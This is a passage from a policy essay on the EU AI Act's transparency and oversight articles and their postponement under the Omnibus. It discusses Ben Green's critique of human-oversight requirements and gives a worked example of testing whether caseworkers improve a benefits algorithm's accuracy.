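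| 14, human oversight | Developer, through design and instructions | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, and override or stop the system. |
| 86, explanation | Deployer | Give people on request a clear account of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and of the main elements of the decision. |

Article 10 addresses the kind of mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found. A developer required to examine what its data are assumed to measure would have to consider whether medical costs represent illness. But the developer does this work itself and gives its records to regulators on request. A hospital or lender gets only the information that Article 13 requires, and the words "where appropriate" give developers considerable discretion.

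Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, so a lender could not avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. It doesn't cover AI in medical devices, so a patient whose bleed the CT tool missed would have to rely on other laws to find out what role the tool played in the diagnosis.

The EU has postponed Articles 10, 13 and 14 through the Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. The Omnibus also gives developers a clearer legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity,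 to look for bias. Without such data, they can't measure whether a system makes more errors for one ethnic group than another.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Many of these laws assume that a person with the right to override a system will make it safer. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be able to override the algorithm, and others call for "meaningful" oversight, for example through explanations.

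Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies expect of them. The policies make things worse by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker, who had no way to catch the error, rather than on the managers who bought the system.

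In *Loomis*, the court allowed a secret score partly because a judge was free to disregard it, without any evidence that judges can tell when they should. Lenders can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR in a similar way, by adding a person who approves whatever the computer recommends. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder, since a score that the lender nearly always follows counts as a decision in itself. Article 14 of the AI Act is more demanding, but it only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and knowing about a bias doesn't prevent it. For most of the uses listed in the Act, developers also assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to test whether the oversight works.

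The objection is weaker when overseers have their own evidence, such as a claimant's payslip, than when they are reviewing a prediction, such as a risk of reoffending. People also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant who has just lost a job can tell a caseworker before any database records it.

### Proof before use

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

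Suppose a benefits agency has an algorithm that is right 90 percent of the time. To test its caseworkers, the agency gives them 1,000 old cases with known answers, including 100 that the algorithm got wrong. The caseworkers reject 60 of the wrong outputs and 45 of the 900 right ones, so they are twelve times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. At this level of accuracy, oversight increases the share of correct decisions only if that ratio is above nine. Here the share rises from 90 to 91.5 percent.

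This would be weak evidence, because the gain is only 15 cases and chance could plausibly have made it anything from about zero to 30. The agency would need several thousand cases to be confident that the caseworkers improve the results at all. It would also need to know the right answers, which is difficult for fraud because agencies usually learn the truth only about people they have investigated.

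A good result might not last either, because caseworkers who know they are taking part in a test will probably concentrate harder than they do in their ordinary work. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray screens that security staff watch. A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims to find out whether its caseworkers had stopped checking.

The most serious problem with Green's proposal is that it could keep out a useful algorithm and leave a worse process in place. Suppose caseworkers alone are right 80 percent of the time and an algorithm is right 90 percent of the time, even if nobody can oversee it well. Rejecting the algorithm would then lead to twice as many errors as using it. Green can reply that errors in a new automated system may be harder to contest, and that an agency shouldn't assume its algorithm is the better option. Both points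 are reasonable, but they call for the agency to test the caseworkers alone, the algorithm alone and the two together on the same cases.

If the algorithm performs best without human review, the agency has no good reason to make caseworkers approve every output and call this a safeguard. Caseworkers' time would be better spent on appeals, where claimants can present facts the algorithm never had.
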